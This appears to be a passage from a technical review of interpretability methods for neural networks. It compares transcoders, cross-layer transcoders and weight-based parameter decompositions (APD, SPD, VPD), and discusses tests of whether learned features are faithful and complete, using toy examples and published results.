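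Later work favours transcoders more clearly. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends them over SAEs trained on MLP outputs, particularly with an added linear path from input to output. According to a summary in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), transcoders had higher average interpretability scores than SAEs with or without this path, and adding it compensated for transcoders' sometimes worse reconstruction.

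*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a network with known features to test whether the latents match them, which interpretability scores do not show. The directions written by the transcoder's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder did better even though its task seems harder than the SAE's, which is to reproduce its own input.

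### A curve that the MLP only rotates

Features chosen to predict one site from another still may not be features that the network uses. For example, an MLP might rotate points in a plane by 90 degrees, mapping (x, y) to (−y, x), when all the data lie on a circle of radius 1. The MLP processes the two coordinates separately and does not use the fact that the points form a circle.

A transcoder can reproduce the rotation exactly with four latents, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). At the point (0.8, 0.6), two of them are active and the L1 penalty is 1.4. Another transcoder could have 360 latents, one for each degree of the circle, each mapping its own short segment to the rotated one. Only one latent is active at a time, the penalty is about 1, and the error is never more than about 0.009. A strong enough sparsity penalty favours the second transcoder. If the circle represented the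 days of the year, the second transcoder's latents would look like meaningful dates, but the MLP applies the same rotation to every date.

The researchers who raised the four problems with activation-only methods accept this objection. They see transcoders and crosscoders as progress, but agree that the ordinary versions can find curve features that the model does not use, and can learn a single "red square" feature instead of separate "red" and "square" features. Jacobian SAEs would not fix the circle either, because each point needs one connection with 360 latents on each side but usually two in the four-latent version.

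The MLP's own Jacobian does distinguish the two transcoders. Moving the point (0.8, 0.6) slightly along the circle moves the MLP's output by the same distance. The four-latent transcoder predicts this. In the other transcoder, the active latent reads only along (0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the movement, so the transcoder predicts no change until the next latent becomes active.

### Matching the Jacobian

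In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) found a similar failure in a trained transcoder. The original network computed the absolute value of each input entry as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). On sparse random inputs, the transcoder recovered these ReLU terms. Olah then set 5% of the inputs to the same point, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder added a latent for that point because using one latent is sparser than using three, although the original network had no separate computation for it.

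At the repeated point, the original network's first three outputs each depend on one input. The new latent makes each of them depend on all three. Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing both matrices in full would take a lot of computation, so training multiplies them by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the right answer on average. With this term, the latent for the repeated point disappeared, though some of the other latents pointed in slightly wrong directions. A Jacobian-matched transcoder is a gradient-informed method. Its extra term would also penalise the 360-latent transcoder.

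Olah presents this as a preliminary note with low confidence. A transcoder can exploit the new term through latents with large weights and very negative offsets, which have steep slopes but values so small that they add little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the Jacobian perfectly is also not necessarily desirable in a network with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also take part in other features, the Jacobian includes small effects of those other features even when they are absent.

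Researchers can also use Jacobians to test transcoders that were trained without them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobian of each MLP and that of its transcoder, for six published transcoders on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Latents that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' similarity in these layers, and the remaining latents reached only about 0.1 on their own. The latents that don't resemble single neurons therefore explain little of how these MLPs respond to small changes in their input.

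*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports a more favourable result, using transcoders to represent how reasoning training had changed the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Adapters with about ten active latents reduced this to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% from fine-tuning the MLPs directly. The match also improved steadily as the researchers replaced adapter layers with the reasoning model's own layers. This suggests that each adapter approximates its own layer instead of relying on later ones to correct its errors. But the adapters only have to represent a change to an existing model, which is easier than replacing its MLPs.

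### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

If several MLPs strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders represent it once per layer. A cross-layer transcoder avoids the repetition. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Anthropic's researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that replacing a model's MLPs with such latents leaves its output unchanged in about half of cases.

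Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and four other organisations, compared the designs on GPT-2. They scored each one by how much of the influence on a prediction they could trace through latents rather than reconstruction errors. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Fine-tuning on the model's output, as Karvonen did with SAEs, did not improve the score. On per-layer transcoders with a linear path, it reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but lowered the score from 0.723 to 0.705.

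Lindsey and colleagues also saw transcoders break up geometric structure. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the transcoders produced latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. This resembles the circle example, except that here the model may well use the helix.

A transcoder that writes to later layers can also misrepresent the steps a network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first MLP computes both XORs and the second combines them. A per-layer transcoder recovered these two steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output, but it had no active latents in the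 second layer. Instead, its first-layer latents activated on particular input combinations and wrote the final answer directly.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because, once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty. Under the usual penalty, a latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as having one vector of length √4 = 2, while four separate latents would count as 4 in total. Real models show signs of the same effect. In the forum version of the paper, a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

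The two designs also explained the same prediction differently. When Gemma-2-2B continued the text of the MIT software licence with "sell", the per-layer transcoders showed general latents for present-tense verbs working together with latents for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb latents and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. Steering with the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is evidence that the original model uses something like them, but the researchers note that the cross-layer explanation could still be right for this prediction, since the correct answer isn't known.

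They suggest adding up the lengths of the vectors written to each layer separately, which would remove the discount. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers.

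## Does decomposing the weights remove the need to decompose activations?

A transcoder is a second network that imitates part of the first, so it can produce the right output through steps that the original does not take. Parameter decomposition instead writes the original network's trained weights as a sum of components, with the aim that each input needs only a few of them. The sum of any subset of these components is itself a set of weights for the original architecture.

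### Three requirements

Put all the weights of a network into one long vector θ. A parameter decomposition splits it as

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each component has as many entries as θ. Infinitely many sets of components satisfy this equation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* narrows them down with three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the output.
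- Simplicity: each component spans few layers, and its matrices have low rank.

The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one and the form uvᵀ. Multiplying an activation by it gives a vector along u whose size is proportional to the activation's component along v. A weight component therefore has its own directions in activation space.

This answers the complaint that activation features may not be the ones the model uses. If no later weight reads x₃, the unused entry in the first section's example, no component needs to read it either, however much it varies. The network that approximates x² with three neurons has output weights (1, 2, 2), so a component of its output layer reads exactly that direction.

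Decomposing the weights also distinguishes the two networks in the colour-and-shape example, which have identical activations, and matches what each network computes. Network A's weight matrix has the row (1, 0, 0, 0) for the colour output and the row (0, 0, 1, 0) for the shape output. With one component per row, a red circle needs only the colour component, a blue square only the shape component, and a red square both. Network B adds "red" and "square" before its ReLU, so it has a single component, which only red squares need.

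### Choosing components by gradient

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, it works as follows:

1. Run the original network and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Use these gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the outputs.
3. Add up the k components with the largest attributions and run the network with only these weights.
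4. Train the components so that this second run gives the same output as the first.

Another loss keeps the sum of all components close to θ, and a further one penalises the singular values of the active components' matrices as a proxy for their rank. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the second run to match some hidden activations. Without this, the selected components could produce the right output through a different computation, as plain end-to-end SAEs do.

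They tested APD on three small networks for which they knew roughly what the components should be. The first was the toy model of superposition that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so there should be five components. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds at most two. APD found all five. Their average cosine similarity to the true columns was 0.998, but they were only 89% as long, which resembles the shrinkage of SAE latents. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 94% as long as the true columns.

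The second network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, so most neurons took part in several functions. APD still learned a component for each function. Removing half of the components changed the output only slightly when the current input needed none of them, but the error rose sharply when the removed half included the needed ones. Some components also contained part of a second function. This happened more often in the third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers. Its components spanned both layers, which no dictionary fitted to a single layer could do.

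The pentagon was harder to decompose than one would expect from its size. Training was brittle and worked only after the researchers computed the attributions in the decomposed model instead of the original.

They had also tried ablating components one at a time, mostly on a network with hand-written weights, and noticed little difference from gradients. Even so, they thought pure gradients would probably not suffice in larger models or other architectures. If so, they planned to use integrated gradients or, more likely, a trained mask. Saturated attention is one reason pure gradients may not suffice.

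### Random ablation

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the gradient attributions with such a mask. SPD addresses two other weaknesses of APD. Every APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, and APD finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings. One of these settings is k, the number of active components, which the user has to choose without knowing how many the network uses.

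SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents uvᵀ. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, an APD component has a million entries, but a rank-one subcomponent needs only 2,000 numbers. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which superposition requires. Subcomponents that are active together can later form larger components.

Each subcomponent has an importance value g between 0 and 1 on every input. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that removing any part of it should leave the output unchanged. A small trained network predicts g from the amount that the subcomponent reads. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

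m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training requires the output to stay the same under these random changes and penalises large values of g. The number of active subcomponents follows from the balance between the two, so nobody has to set k.

Changing many subcomponents at once also detects redundancy, which gradients and single ablations both miss. In the earlier example y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with x₁ = x₂ = 1, either input alone keeps y at 1. Suppose a different subcomponent supplies each input, and both have importance g = 0. Half of the time, their random strengths add up to less than 1 and y falls, so training would have to raise the importance of at least one.

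SPD recovered the known components in all of APD's toy models and in two harder models whose components APD could not recover. It also avoided shrinkage and was less sensitive to settings. SPD is still gradient-informed because it trains on the network's output, but unlike APD, it does not use gradients to determine which components count as active.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

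*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD to a whole language model except for its embedding and unembedding matrices. The new version is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Besides random masks, VPD uses masks optimised by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible within the limits set by the importance values.

VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens. In some earlier decompositions, a single subcomponent served two unrelated functions, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, so being rank one did not guarantee that a subcomponent was simple. VPD now computes the importance values with a single transformer that takes as input the activations from all layers and the entire text, including later tokens.

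VPD split the four-layer model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, with an average of 205 active per token. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with different selections of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Cross-entropy loss | Training compute matched |
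|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row is the one that matters for an explanation because it uses only the subcomponents that the method marks as active, about 205 of them. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported after replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE reconstruction. VPD replaces a whole model with a similar loss of performance, but the model is tiny, and the two measurements are comparable only if both models used their training compute about as efficiently.

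Robustness to the worst masks is limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny interference effects from many unused parts until they change the output. But they expect better training could achieve much more robustness than this, though they do not know how much is enough.

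This uncertainty matters because robustness rules out made-up components. Without it, a decomposition could contain a separate component for every text, each giving the right output for that text alone, plus a remainder that makes the total equal the original weights. Such a decomposition would be perfectly faithful in the technical sense but show nothing about how the network works.

### Comparison with transcoders

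The same requirement should prevent feature splitting. A transcoder can use 360 latents, one for each degree, to represent the earlier MLP that only rotates points on a circle. If a weight decomposition had 360 subcomponents like these and marked only one as important at each point, the masks would leave many of the others partly switched on. Most of these would also respond to the point, so the output would be too long and point in the wrong direction.

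In the language model, VPD ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents (those active at least once per million tokens), whether it started with half or four times the usual number. Transcoders used nearly all their latents at dictionary sizes of both 4,000 and 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD does not split features merely because more subcomponents are available. The final number could still be wrong, since it also depends on the penalties.

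Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced all four MLPs at once, either with VPD's subcomponents or with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. VPD increased the loss less at equal sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per weight matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's output, while these transcoders trained on each layer's activations. When the objectives matched, VPD no longer had a general advantage. Its performance still depended less on the training objective, while the transcoders overfitted to theirs.

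They also compared how readable the units were by giving a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained on activations once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. It did better than transcoders trained on the output.

Unlike transcoders for MLPs, weight components can describe attention mechanisms that span several heads. Every query and key subcomponent in the second layer had weights in several attention heads. One pair seemed to make the heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent changed it little. A head-by-head analysis would have split this single mechanism into several.

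In one editing test, Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". Fine-tuning low-rank additions to the same matrix on ten examples caused fewer side effects on nearby tokens than this manual edit, but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects in both places. The researchers chose this behaviour because few subcomponents seemed to control it, so the test shows that such edits can work but doesn't show that they usually do.

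VPD also does not yet explain how its subcomponents interact. To trace how one subcomponent influences another, Bushnaq and colleagues returned to gradient attributions, which have known errors. The resulting graphs show which subcomponents influence which others, but they lack the functions needed to compute the output from them.

### Larger models, cost and settings

*Weights Read and Write Features* decomposes all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 components. GPT-2 small appears to be the largest language model that such a method has covered in full. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B are much larger, but the experiments on them decomposed only one matrix each.

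The method reaches this size by dropping part of the original proposal. It trains an SAE-like encoder on the residual stream, and each latent switches one weight component on or off. The active components have to reproduce only the output of their own matrix, so training needs no gradients from the rest of the network. No loss requires all components to sum to the original weights, or the output to stay the same under random ablations. The paper shows that a transcoder is a special case of this design. If faithfulness to the weights is part of the definition, VPD's model with 67 million parameters appears to be the largest decomposed so far.

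The paper also tested VPD on one matrix in each of the three models, with the same odd-one-out test. Guessing would give a score of 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with weight components | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Ignoring VPD's importance values below 0.1 raised its score on GPT-2 to 0.53 but left it at 0.22 and 0.26 on the larger models. The researchers found that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, and adjusting it automatically during training did not help much. These researchers have a rival method, and VPD's developers might have tuned VPD better. But sensitivity to settings is one of the main objections to parameter decomposition, and SPD was an attempt to remove that sensitivity.

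The new method's components also correspond to something in the original weights, even though the method doesn't force them to sum to those weights. In Qwen-3-8B, the researchers picked an SAE feature at the matrix's output, then subtracted the components that seemed to affect that feature most from the original matrix. The feature's share of the total change was 6.7 times as high as when they subtracted random components. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

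The other practical objection is the amount of compute required. SPD solved the memory problem, but VPD still has to run the whole network under many masks and pass gradients back through it. Training each matrix on its own output takes less compute, but it reintroduces a weakness of local SAEs, because the loss no longer reflects which parts of that output matter later. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reducing compute another way, by decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts. This would suit an investigation of one behaviour but would leave out components that those texts do not use.

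### Dictionaries of training gradients

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) also produces directions in weight space, but it does so by applying dictionary learning to the gradients of the training loss with respect to the weights. Each gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the model to do better on one training example, so the method decomposes these changes rather than the network itself.

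The model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs by training small additions to its attention matrices. Rosser computed one gradient per pair, with respect to these additions only, then compressed the gradients to 6,800 dimensions and rescaled them so that high-curvature directions did not dominate. A sparse dictionary then represented each gradient as a combination of a few of 500 directions, called atoms.

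To test whether an atom reflected a real pattern, Rosser took the 20 examples that used it most and measured the average cosine similarity between their original gradients. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and five scored above 0.5. The highest-scoring atoms corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic, rather than topics such as science or history.

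Adding an atom to the weights or subtracting it often changed the model's behaviour. One atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94% in one direction and lowered it to zero in the other. Another stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done on half of the test questions. The effects were uneven, though. An atom for numbered lists lowered their share from 58% to 8% in one direction but raised it only to 59% in the other. The atom for bulleted lists had a similarity score of 0.103, so an atom can steer the model strongly without a high score.

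The atoms add up to approximations of gradients, but they need not add up to the network's weights. They describe how training on examples would change the weights, which can differ from what the current weights do. For instance, when the model is already confident and correct, these gradients nearly vanish, even though the network still contains the weights that produce the answer. Gradient Atoms can therefore find directions that control behaviour, but it does not divide the network into parts.

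### What the weights leave open

The most fundamental objection to starting from weights is that they have no meaning by themselves. A component uvᵀ reads from direction v and writes to direction u, but what v represents depends on which inputs produce activations along it.

The data also affect which components a method finds. Network A's matrix has another exact split into two rank-one components. One reads half the sum of "red" and "square" and adds it to both outputs. The other reads half their difference, adds it to the colour output and subtracts it from the shape output. The number of components that each object needs depends on the split:

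| Object | Colour and shape | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 2 |
| Blue square | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 |

If all four objects are equally common, the first split needs 1 component on average and the second needs 1.25, so minimality favours the first split, into colour and shape. If instead 80% of the objects are red squares, 10% are red circles and 10% are blue squares, the averages are 1.8 and 1.2, and minimality favours the second split. In both splits, removing any unneeded component leaves the output unchanged, so random or adversarial masks would not change which split is preferred. The same weights can therefore have different best decompositions on different data. *Weights Read and Write Features* makes the same point in general terms and uses it to justify fitting weight components together with activation features.

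Defenders of parameter decomposition can reply that all the methods here use data as well as weights. APD, SPD and VPD run the network on data to determine which components it needs, and researchers interpret the components by looking at texts on which they are active. A weight decomposition can also supply activation features as a by-product. In the pentagon, the five components write along the five feature directions, so finding those directions doesn't require a separate SAE.

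This reply works best for components that are active on few inputs. It works less well for the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, whose two halves are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Knowing that they are active gives almost no information about the current text. The information that attention carries forward depends on the activations at the earlier tokens. Other subcomponents in the same layer provide some of the missing information, because some respond only to conjunctions or to words about time.

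Sometimes there are no such specialised parts. The MLP that rotates a circle uses the same two-dimensional map for every point. If the points stood for dates, nearly every date would need the same two components, so a list of active components would not distinguish one date from another. The dates would differ in the values those components read, so the activations would still need to be described.

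## How can one tell whether a decomposition is faithful and complete?

A decomposition is faithful if its parts are ones the network uses, and complete if they account for everything that matters to the output. A small loss increase does not establish either property, because quite different dictionaries can preserve a network's predictions about equally well. Researchers have therefore tried other tests, most of them on SAEs.

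### Setting latents to zero or doubling them

Jack Lindsey's experiment at Anthropic used an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, he sampled activations on which it was active, set the latent to zero or doubled it, and ran the rest of the model. He then compared the average rise in loss with the rise from other changes of the same size.

Matching the size is necessary because any large enough change will damage the predictions. Random directions are still a weak comparison, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and SAE latents probably concentrate in the directions that matter more. Lindsey therefore also used a stricter control. Rescaling latents raised the loss considerably more than expected by chance.

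This is evidence that activation-only latents affect the model's computation. The test can also show that a latent has no effect. If a latent represented only x₃, the unused entry in the first section's example, setting that latent to zero would change nothing.

Removing a latent had a much greater effect than doubling it, although both move the activation the same distance. Lee and Heimersheim found a possible reason in GPT-2. Perturbations that subtract part of the current activation change the output more than those that do not, even when both are random vectors with realistic covariance. Part of the effect of ablation may therefore come from removing something that was present, whatever its direction. When they pushed activations along latents that were inactive in the text, the effect was larger or smaller than that of realistic random directions, depending on the SAE's type and L0.

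A direction that is only close to a true feature would also pass Lindsey's test. Suppose the output depends on one direction v in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space. Pushing the activation along a latent 60 degrees away from v moves it along v by half the length of the push. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 with v, so the badly aligned latent has about 14 times the effect of a random direction.

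A latent can also pass the test if it combines features that the network uses separately. In the colour-and-shape example, removing a "red square" latent from a red square has a large effect, changing both of network A's outputs from 1 to 0, even though network A uses colour and shape separately.

### Reading a feature and changing it

Even for a feature that the network does use, the best direction for reading its value can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose an activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of two features and their directions overlap:

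d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Adding d₁ to the activation raises f₁ by 1 and leaves f₂ unchanged, so d₁ is the right direction for changing the first feature. But the dot product of the activation with d₁ is f₁ + 0.6f₂, which mixes in the second feature. To read f₁ alone, you need r₁ = (1, −0.75), because r₁ · d₁ = 1 and r₁ · d₂ = 0. Adding r₁ to the activation would raise f₁ by about 1.56 and lower f₂ by about 0.94. d₁ and r₁ point the same way only if d₁ and d₂ are at right angles.

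An SAE with separate encoder and decoder directions can represent this difference, because it reads a latent's value along the encoder direction and writes it along the decoder direction. Costa and Tolooshams point out that interference at the encoder therefore need not be symmetric. The amount that latent 1 picks up from latent 2 depends on latent 1's encoder direction and latent 2's decoder direction, so latent 1 can pick up interference from latent 2 even when latent 2 picks up none from latent 1.

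Rescaling a latent mainly tests its decoder direction, but a latent with the right direction can still give the wrong value for its feature. It could be active on the wrong texts, and it can also be silent when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues report a toy experiment by Bal on 22 features for which an SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of these latents stayed silent whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary up to 17 did.

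### Edits with a known correct result

Steering tests often lack a standard for what the output should be. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) obtained one from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Three attributes describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name (the correct answer), and which of them comes first. They used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary as a reference, then applied the same tests to SAEs.

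For sufficiency, they replaced activations a with their reconstructions a′ and measured how well the model still did the task. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept the rest, replacing a with

mean(a) + (a − a′)

If the dictionary has captured everything relevant to the task, performance should fall as far as it does when the mean replaces the whole activation. If performance stays high, the part the dictionary misses, a − a′, still contains enough information for the task. A dictionary can pass the first test and fail the second because the activation may contain the same information twice.

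The third test uses two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as the non-repeated name. An algorithm may replace only a few latents of the first prompt's activation with latents from the second's. The edit succeeds if the model behaves as it does when the whole second activation replaces the first. The algorithm can choose different latents for each prompt, so the test does not require latents that match human concepts.

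The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. Some learned only the stronger of two relevant attributes, even when it was only slightly stronger. Others split a binary attribute into many latents. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer edits than SAEs trained on general text, although Shi and colleagues note that the task-specific SAEs were also tuned more thoroughly.

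This kind of test is among the most informative because the correct effect is known and because trained dictionaries did much better than one with frozen random directions. But it covers only one well-understood task. It also doesn't identify the network's units, since different sets of latents can produce the same edit.

The result of an ablation can also depend on the reference value. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a search for the attention head that controls a latent in Gemma-2-2B. Setting heads to zero identified a different head than setting them to their mean.

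### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of learned features should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. They then computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

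In many settings, these scores were about as high for random networks as for trained ones, especially in larger models. Reconstruction was also similar. The scores fell close to chance only in another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

One explanation is that text already has sparse structure, and random layers preserve much of it. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same code, which an SAE may still be able to find. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with ReLU can even make their inputs look sparser. A latent can therefore be readable because of the data and the architecture, even if the network has learned no computation.

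In trained models, each latent's activity spread over more distinct tokens in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, whereas latents in random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The sparsity of connections between Jacobian SAE latents also distinguishes trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average readability scores cannot show what SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there.

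Tests with a known state show a larger gap. Shi and colleagues summarise work on transformers trained on chess moves, where researchers know the position on the board. One score, coverage, measures how well single latents track board properties. Another measures how well confident latents can reconstruct the board:

| Source of board information | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
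| SAEs, random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear classifiers, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs clearly found information that the network had learned, but they missed much of what linear classifiers could read from the same activations. A simple cue can also inflate the board reconstruction score. At the first layer, where classifiers find little board information, the score was 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares.

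Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the SAE's directions at or near their random starting values and trained its other parameters. According to Shi and colleagues, these SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting a concept from one latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on changing one attribute of an entity without changing others. Such scores are therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are correct.

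### Agreement between seeds

If a network has one true set of features and a method finds it, two training runs should return the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained local SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

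Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its best available match in another run had a similarity of 0.10.

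Agreement was lower for wider dictionaries and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs with the usual L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which may explain why Braun and colleagues found that local ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar directions from two seeds. Stable L0 and loss increase don't guarantee stable latents. Both measures were stable across seeds for every type of SAE that Braun and colleagues trained, including plain end-to-end SAEs, whose latents differed considerably.

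Two SAEs can cover the same structure with different latents. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both have the same loss, because one dictionary is a rotated copy of the other. The most similar latents across the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's criterion would count none as shared, even though both SAEs found the same plane.

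*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) gives evidence for this explanation. SAEs trained on synthetic data with different seeds recovered the same subspaces but divided them into different latents. In language models, the stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on predictions. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The low overlap that Paulo and Belrose report may therefore exaggerate how much the SAEs differ in the computation they capture. But a single latent from one run may still be an arbitrary choice among several.

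Agreement between seeds does not establish faithfulness either. It rules out some arbitrary results but cannot detect a bias that all runs share. PCA returns the same axes every time, apart from signs and ties. If a sparsity penalty favours a "red square" latent over separate "red" and "square" latents, it can do so in every run, whichever of the two networks follows the layer.

### Error nodes and the unexplained part

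Marks and colleagues (2024) built sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of the latents that matter for a task and the connections between them. The graphs also include an error node for each SAE, which contains whatever that SAE fails to reconstruct, so they are complete by construction. An SAE with no latents would also give a complete graph, with no loss increase and only one node per site, because its error node would contain the whole activation. But as Anthropic pointed out, it would explain nothing, because an error node is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation and no interpretation. Completeness is therefore informative only if one also measures how much of the computation depends on the error nodes.

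The error nodes had a large effect in Marks and colleagues' circuits. Shi and colleagues report that removing these nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits small enough for the researchers to interpret recovered only 21% of the model's performance on the task, relative to a baseline with every node set to its average value.

Published estimates of the unexplained share use at least three different measures. Shi and colleagues collect the following, here converted to the share left unexplained:

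| Model and method | Measure | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs | Variance of the activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, very wide SAEs (extrapolated) | Variance of the activations | 19% |
| 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders | Influence from input to output | 63% |
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | Influence from input to output | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, circuit graphs | Prompts without a satisfying explanation | About 75% |

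The figures cannot be averaged or ranked against each other. The last one is the researchers' rough judgement. The influence measure weights each path through the graph by its strength and counts how much passes through an error node. Cross-layer transcoders have an advantage on this measure because their paths are shorter (2.3 steps on average, compared with 3.7) and so are less likely to include an error node. That advantage is partly spurious if the transcoders skip steps that the network takes.

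The Gemma estimate comes from a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained variance of SAEs with m latents:

0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

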